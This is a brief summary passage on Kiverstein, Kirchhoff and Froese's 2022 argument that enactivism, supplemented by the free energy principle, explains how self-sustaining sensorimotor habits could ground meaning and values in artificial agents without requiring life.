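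Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese (2022) apply enactivist ideas to artificial agents in *The Problem of Meaning*. They observe that organisms respond to what is relevant in a given context, an ability engineers have found hard to build into artificial agents. They consider the proposal to design agents with self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving as a basis for values and goals. They argue that the free energy principle can help model such patterns formally, but that it needs enactivism to explain why anything has meaning for the agent. A habit of sensing and moving can sustain itself without a metabolism, so an agent would not have to be alive to meet this version of the condition.
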